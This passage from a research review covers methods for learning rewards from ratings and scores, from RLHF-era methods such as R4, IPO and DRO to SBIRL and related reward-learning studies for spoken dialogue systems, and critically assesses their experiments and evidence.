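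*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes clear that comparisons can determine only differences in reward. This is useful when a judge adds a point to every score, because the judge's comparisons stay the same, but it is a drawback when all the options are bad. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) note that a person comparing two poor trajectories can call them equal but cannot say that both are poor.

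Their own study also shows why the ratings might be unreliable. Eight people rated short clips of simulated robots, 100 for each task, and chose how many rating levels to use, from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a level, and people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Least squares would treat the step from 3 to 4 as the same size for every rater.

Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, uses the order of the ratings but not the spacing between them. It repeatedly draws one trajectory from each rating level, ranks the trajectories by their predicted returns, and adjusts the reward to reduce the squared difference between these ranks and the levels. If the ratings are consistent and the reward model is flexible enough, the solutions are exactly the rewards that order the levels correctly. In tests with simulated feedback, R4 achieved higher final returns than three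 preference-based methods and an earlier rating-based one in four of six robot tasks. The budget allowed as many comparisons as ratings, so the preference-based methods used twice as many trajectories. This is good evidence that ratings can compete with comparisons, although the simulated raters had none of the human raters' quirks. With the human ratings, R4 again beat the earlier rating-based method, but Kharyal and colleagues did not collect human comparisons or test a direct regression like SBIRL.

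The participants rated the workload of judging at an average of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found rating less effortful than comparing. There is some evidence that magnitudes also take little extra time to collect. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), labellers said how much they would pay for the response they preferred, and reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. Training on these amounts gave a mean squared error 56% lower than training on the preference order. Pooling amounts from several people requires putting them on a common scale, according to the same paper.

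Someone who already has scores can still learn from the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared fitting scores directly with fitting the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Subtraction removes anything that raises or lowers all of a prompt's scores together, but it also discards information about their level. In simulations, direct fitting chose better actions when there were no such shifts, but fitting differences became the better option as the shifts grew. Lee and colleagues then tested both methods on picking good responses to 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 language-model responses to each. Fitting differences did significantly better with at least 64 scored responses per prompt, and with 512 it cut the shortfall from the best choice by 9.7% to 24%. Other AI models supplied these scores, so the test doesn't show how human inconsistency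 would affect the result.

The same idea would work in SBIRL if each judge scored several dialogues. Subtracting each judge's average score, and the average feature totals of the dialogues that judge scored, would correct for judges who are generally harsh or generous. It would not correct for a judge who spreads scores more widely than the others, and a user who rates only one dialogue would contribute nothing.

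*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles* (Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets, 2020) combines demonstrations with scores or preferences. An expert describes how good the demonstrations are as a group by giving a distribution of returns, and the algorithm looks for a reward that reproduces it. Many rewards do, because swapping the values of two equally common states can leave the distribution unchanged. A few comparisons or scored trajectories help determine which states should have high values. Policies trained on the resulting rewards outperformed the demonstrations.

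### Piot's later work on scored responses

Piot has since co-written papers on both kinds of data. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) shows that if one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model makes the reward gap between them infinite, and the penalty for straying from the original model can then have no effect on training. The paper's alternative, IPO, fits each pair to a finite target using squared error.

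A year later, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced direct reward optimisation (DRO), a method for learning from single scored responses, in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. Piot is the last author and one of four credited with equal contributions. The argument for scores is partly the same as in 2016: such data are cheaper and already exist. Users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response, while comparisons usually require paid raters. Richemond and colleagues add that choosing between two responses gets harder as models improve.

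DRO minimises the average of

(r − V(x) − τ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)])²

where r is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. V(x) is a learned baseline for the prompt, and τ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Suppose a response has a score of 1, the baseline is 0.4 and τ is 1. The error is zero when the logarithm equals 0.6, so training pushes the model to make that response about 1.8 times as likely as before. If every response to a prompt scored one point higher, the baseline would rise by one and the policy would stay the same. DRO thus gets some of the benefit of comparisons from single scores.

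Like SBIRL, DRO fits whole-output scores by squared error and can learn from responses that another system produced. But SBIRL relies on a separate algorithm to find the policy, while DRO treats a whole response as one action and trains the policy directly, without a reward model. Richemond and colleagues also derive the squared error differently, from the formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the resemblance is not evidence that one method grew out of the other.

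Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO, another method that learns from single responses, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged the results in pairs. It chose DRO's responses 63.4% of the time for a model with 770 million parameters and 57.5% of the time for one with 3 billion. DRO's training data gave it an advantage, because it included the numerical scores, while KTO's showed only whether each score was above or below average. They did not test DRO against a method trained on pairs of responses, and they acknowledge that their experiments covered few tasks and fairly small models.

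## Use in spoken dialogue systems

A spoken dialogue system is usually a chain of five modules. A speech recogniser turns the caller's voice into text, and a second module extracts its meaning. The dialogue manager then selects the next action, such as asking for a date, confirming what the caller meant or accepting an offer. The last two modules put that action into words and convert the words to speech.

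The dialogue manager needs a reward to learn these decisions, but nobody states the requirements for a good phone call in numbers. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin point out in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (2013) that the designer must decide whether finishing the task matters more than avoiding misheard sentences, when in the dialogue to give rewards, and how large to make them. PARADISE, an evaluation framework from 1997, partly addresses this by predicting user satisfaction as a weighted sum of task completion and penalties for factors such as the number of turns. Critics object that the weighted sum has no theoretical or experimental basis. It is also often impossible to determine in a live system whether the caller got what they wanted.

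Human demonstrations are another option, but for some decisions no expert can demonstrate the right choice. For example, the appointment system that El Asri and colleagues studied in 2012 chose between a neutral, a calm and a dynamic speaking style, and nobody knew which one callers would prefer.

### Rated calls and simulated restaurant searches

The 2012 study used 740 calls to this system, which books technician visits for faulty landlines. After each call, the user filled in a questionnaire that gave an overall rating between −1 and 1. El Asri and colleagues represented calls using only nine states, most of which corresponded to a phase of the dialogue. They soon had to add a tenth state for callers who hung up, because without it the learned rewards scored every such call incorrectly.

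El Asri and colleagues learned rewards from 540 calls and tested them on the other 200. The return differed from the user's rating by an average of 0.29 with distance minimisation, the regression later renamed SBIRL, and 0.31 with their other method, reward shaping. Reward shaping first estimates the value V of each state from the ratings of the calls that pass through it. It then rewards each transition from s to s′ with γV(s′) − V(s), so the system gets credit as soon as the dialogue moves to a more promising state. An error of 0.29 is hard to judge because they do not report the error of a constant guess. The errors fell to 0.07 and 0.03 respectively when they replaced the ratings with a formula based on task completion, time-outs, rejected utterances and turns, which the states largely captured.

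Some of the largest errors came from calls that booked the wrong date. Users wanted a particular appointment and gave poor ratings when they accepted a different one, but the system recorded both outcomes as "appointment booked". Suppose that 80% of booked calls get the right date and a rating of 0.8, and the rest get the wrong date and a rating of −0.6. The best single value for "booked" is 0.52, which overrates the wrong-date calls by 1.12 and underrates the others by 0.28. Collecting more calls would not fix this, because the system does not record the caller's goal.

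El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin returned to this problem in *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference*. Their method learns a reward from a scored corpus in which task completion is known exactly, for use in live dialogues where it is not. On dialogues with a restaurant-finding system, this reward predicted performance better than one learned without the transfer step.

The 2012 study did not train a policy. In 2013, El Asri and colleagues trained one with a simulated user of a restaurant guide, who had to specify a location, price range and type of food. They scored each dialogue with a formula that subtracted 3 points for each item left empty, 0.75 for each wrong item and 0.015 for each turn, and added 0.25 for each correct item. They compared the two learned rewards with a reward given only at the end of the dialogue, scaled so that the return equalled the score exactly. The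 table gives the results on 200 new dialogues after learning from 600, with 95% confidence intervals for the score.

| Reward | Score | Turns | Items confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Distance minimisation | 0.062 ± 0.10 | 7.72 | 0 |
| Only at the end | 0.007 ± 0.10 | 8.55 | 0.8 |

All three intervals overlap. Even the gap between reward shaping and the end-only reward is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. With 2,300 dialogues, the scores were 0.13, 0.08 and 0.04. This pattern is weak evidence that rewards during the dialogue help most when data are scarce.

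None of the policies left an item empty, so their scores imply an average of about 0.45 wrong items per dialogue with reward shaping, 0.57 with distance minimisation and 0.61 with the end-only reward. Reward shaping led to a policy that confirmed everything. Its dialogues took about four more turns than those with distance minimisation, which lowered the score by only 0.06 points, while the extra accuracy raised it by twice as much. The 2016 study nevertheless built on distance minimisation, the method with the regression guarantees, and did not test reward shaping again.

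### The DINASTI corpus

The group needed ratings from people for the 2016 study. *DINASTI* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2014) describes a corpus of 1,734 calls in French to a new version of the appointment system. The callers were 385 employees of the telecoms company Orange, who had volunteered by email and could each call up to five times. A web page gave them instructions to imagine that their landline had failed and a calendar with their free slots. The caller and the system shared only one free slot, so they had to negotiate.

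The system made its choices at random. It could open the negotiation by asking for a date, by narrowing down the week, day and half-day, or by reading out a list of free slots. After the caller proposed a date, it could move on, repeat what it had understood, or ask whether that was correct. It also chose which help message to give, how to handle silence, and whether to reveal its own calendar. The corpus therefore contains each option about equally often in each situation.

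After each call, the volunteers reported whether they had booked an appointment, when it was, and whether it was in one of their free slots, information that the system's own records had lacked in 2012. The volunteers also rated the dialogue overall from 1 to 10 and answered questions about how easy, efficient and fluid it had been. El Asri and colleagues warn that people who pretend to need an engineer are less committed than customers with a dead phone line, and that real calendars would look different. The researchers therefore annotated the calls only with features that a live system can compute, so that it could keep learning from real customers.

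### The 2016 experiment

Piot joined the dialogue work with the 2016 paper. El Asri and colleagues began by fitting an ordinal logistic regression, which predicts an ordered category such as a rating of 7 or 8, to DINASTI. Its inputs were the number of turns, the number of utterances the recogniser rejected, the recogniser's average confidence, and task completion. The model can score any dialogue for which these four values are known, including one with no human caller.

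They then simulated the caller. For each dialogue, the caller and the system each assigned random values between 0 and 1 to 30 slots. The caller accepted only their five favourite slots, and proposed one of those whenever the system offered any other. The system offered slots in its own order of preference. When the caller made a proposal, the system could accept it, refuse it and offer another slot, repeat it as an implicit confirmation, or ask explicitly whether it was right. The simulated recogniser had a word error rate of 10%. With the settings in the paper, it would reject about 84% of misheard utterances and 16% of correctly understood ones.

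A policy that acted at random produced 500, 1,000 or 1,500 simulated dialogues, and the rating model scored them. SBIRL learned from these scored dialogues, so real callers influenced the experiment only through the rating model.

Each state combined the caller's latest move, the number of turns and rejections, the average recognition confidence, and the value to the system of the slot under discussion. An automatic procedure divided these numbers into ranges, which gave an average of 48.5 states with 500 dialogues, 71.8 with 1,000 and 79.5 with 1,500. SBIRL then computed a reward, and SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used it to learn a policy over 5,000 new simulated dialogues. El Asri and colleagues tested the policy on another 2,000 dialogues and ran the whole procedure 100 times for each amount of data.

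They compared the results with one handcrafted policy, which always confirmed implicitly. It then accepted a slot if the slot's value to the system was at least 0.5 or the dialogue had reached 15 turns. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Handcrafted | SBIRL, 500 dialogues | SBIRL, 1,000 dialogues | SBIRL, 1,500 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8.266 ± 0.008 | 8.373 ± 0.006 | 8.424 ± 0.006 | 8.446 ± 0.005 |
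| Turns | 6.547 ± 0.036 | 5.568 ± 0.035 | 4.938 ± 0.027 | 4.776 ± 0.025 |
| Rejected utterances | 0.73 ± 0.008 | 0.541 ± 0.006 | 0.469 ± 0.005 | 0.44 ± 0.005 |
| Task completion | 0.878 ± 0.006 | 0.796 ± 0.001 | 0.791 ± 0.001 | 0.79 ± 0.001 |

With data from 1,500 dialogues, the predicted rating rose by 0.18 points on a ten-point scale, dialogues became 27% shorter, and task completion fell by about 10%. Nearly all of the fall in task completion had already occurred with 500 dialogues, and the additional data mainly shortened the dialogues further.

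### Shorter calls, less suitable appointments

"Task completion" here is not the share of successful calls. El Asri and colleagues define it as the value of the agreed slot to the caller plus half its value to the system. The simulated caller only ever agrees to one of five favourites out of 30, and these are worth about 0.9 to the caller on average, whatever the system does. Apart from the occasional misheard date, the loss must therefore fall on the system's side. The learned policies probably save turns by settling for slots that suit the company less, where the handcrafted policy holds out for better ones. (The caller's 0.9 alone is more than any figure in the last row of the table, so El Asri and colleagues presumably rescaled the measure, perhaps by dividing it by its maximum of 1.5. They do not mention doing so.)

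The simulation therefore leaves out callers who accept a date they did not want, which was the main problem in 2012. A policy that hurried real callers into poor appointments could do much worse than these figures suggest.

El Asri and colleagues accept this trade-off because dialogue length is well known to strongly influence user satisfaction. This is reasonable, but their 2012 paper cites evidence that task completion was crucial to users of the earlier appointment system. The rating model accounts for both, so the score of 8.446 already includes a penalty for less suitable slots. The result depends on whether the model weighs the two correctly, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does. Long calls often involve misunderstandings, so their low ratings may reflect those more than the length. The model was also estimated from the DINASTI calls, which averaged more than 12 exchanges.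 It was then mostly used to rate much shorter dialogues, since the best learned policy needed fewer than five turns.

A more basic weakness is that the same model supplied the scores for both learning and evaluation. If the model scores short dialogues too highly, SBIRL learns to produce them and receives an inflated evaluation score. The narrow confidence intervals cover only chance variation between simulated dialogues, not errors in the model. No person talked to the learned policies or rated them.

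The test was also easier than learning directly from people's ratings. People rate inconsistently, while a fitted model always gives the same score for the same four inputs, and three of those inputs were part of the state. The conditions were similar to those of the 2012 test with a formula, in which the error of distance minimisation was 0.07 instead of 0.29. The policy was compared only with a simple handcrafted rule, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from SBIRL. A policy trained on the same scores, with a reward given only at the end of each dialogue, might have done as well. The experiment still shows that the method can turn a rating model into a working policy with a few hundred dialogues.

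### Piot's other conversational agents

Piot's other work on conversation in these years used demonstrations. With Pietquin and Geist, he studied when an animated character should laugh. Geist describes two settings. In one, a person and the character watch a funny video together. In the other, a player must answer the character's questions without saying "yes" or "no", while a second person looks on. The character receives measurements of each person's laughter, smiles and speech, along with the state of the game, and must decide whether and how to laugh.

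It is hard to say what such an agent should maximise, but easy to find an expert, because a person can take the character's place while researchers annotate when that person laughs. For the choice between speaking styles, by contrast, researchers had ratings but no experts. In *Predicting when to laugh with structured classification* (2014), Piot, Pietquin and Geist report that imitation produced behaviour similar to people's in the yes/no game. In *Imitation Learning Applied to Embodied Conversational Agents* (2015), they compared several imitation algorithms and also predicted how to laugh. A regularised classifier performed well on real data. According to Geist, the laughter problem partly motivated RCAL, the group's classifier that takes account of consequences, because people's reactions to a laugh are so difficult to simulate.

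Piot co-wrote *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (Strub, de Vries and colleagues, 2017), a study of a guessing game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to find out which object in a picture the other has in mind. The agent builds its questions word by word from a vocabulary of nearly 5,000 words. It learned first from about 150,000 human games, and then by reinforcement learning with simulated partners. The second stage improved task completion by 10% over the first. The final guess is either right or wrong, so the reward did not have to be inferred from anyone's opinion.

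### Learning from users at Cambridge

Researchers at the University of Cambridge also wanted to compute rewards for dialogues with callers whose goals are unknown, and they tested the resulting policies on people. In *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015), they note that El Asri and her co-authors had not tried to learn a policy with real users. Their system gave information about restaurants, and they used a neural network to predict from the record of each dialogue whether it had succeeded. They trained the network on simulated dialogues, in which the user's goal is known. The system earned 20 points for a success and lost 1 for each turn.

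Paid workers then held 500 dialogues with the system while it learned. A comparison system used the goals the researchers had assigned to the workers, and learned only from dialogues in which the worker's opinion agreed with an objective check. It needed about 850 dialogues to collect 500 usable ones. In a final test with 600 new dialogues, workers judged 89.5% successful with the network's reward and 84.9% with the comparison system's reward. Su and colleagues conclude only that the network did at least as well, and the margins of error do not support a stronger conclusion.

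The next version did not use simulated training data. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a success predictor, which also estimated its own uncertainty, while the dialogue manager was learning. After an initial period, if the predicted chance of success was between 15% and 85%, the system asked users whether they had found all the information they wanted. Otherwise it relied on the prediction. It made about 150 requests in 850 dialogues, while a comparison system asked every time and treated every answer as correct. Over the last 350 dialogues, users reported success in 90.9% of dialogues with the selective system and 87.1% with the other, a statistically significant difference. Su and colleagues attribute the difference to the predictor's allowance for careless answers.

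The predictor had a weakness similar to that of the 2012 rewards. Among the dialogues for which it did not ask for user feedback, users considered 204 to be failures, and it classified only 52% of these correctly. The system therefore received the full reward for nearly a hundred failed dialogues. Still, the evidence is stronger than that of the 2016 SBIRL experiment because people judged these policies.

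In the Cambridge approach, users decide whether a dialogue succeeded, but the designer decides that a success is worth 20 turns. SBIRL also tries to learn from users' ratings how many turns a success is worth. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a reward focused on success may be too simple for many commercial systems.

Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found that most work on dialogue managers still used a handwritten reward, with a large bonus for success, a large penalty for failure and a small penalty for each turn. Researchers also still tested policies most often with simulated users. Kwan and colleagues consider these tests a poor guide to how well a system helps people, and recommend that evaluations focus on human users' overall satisfaction.
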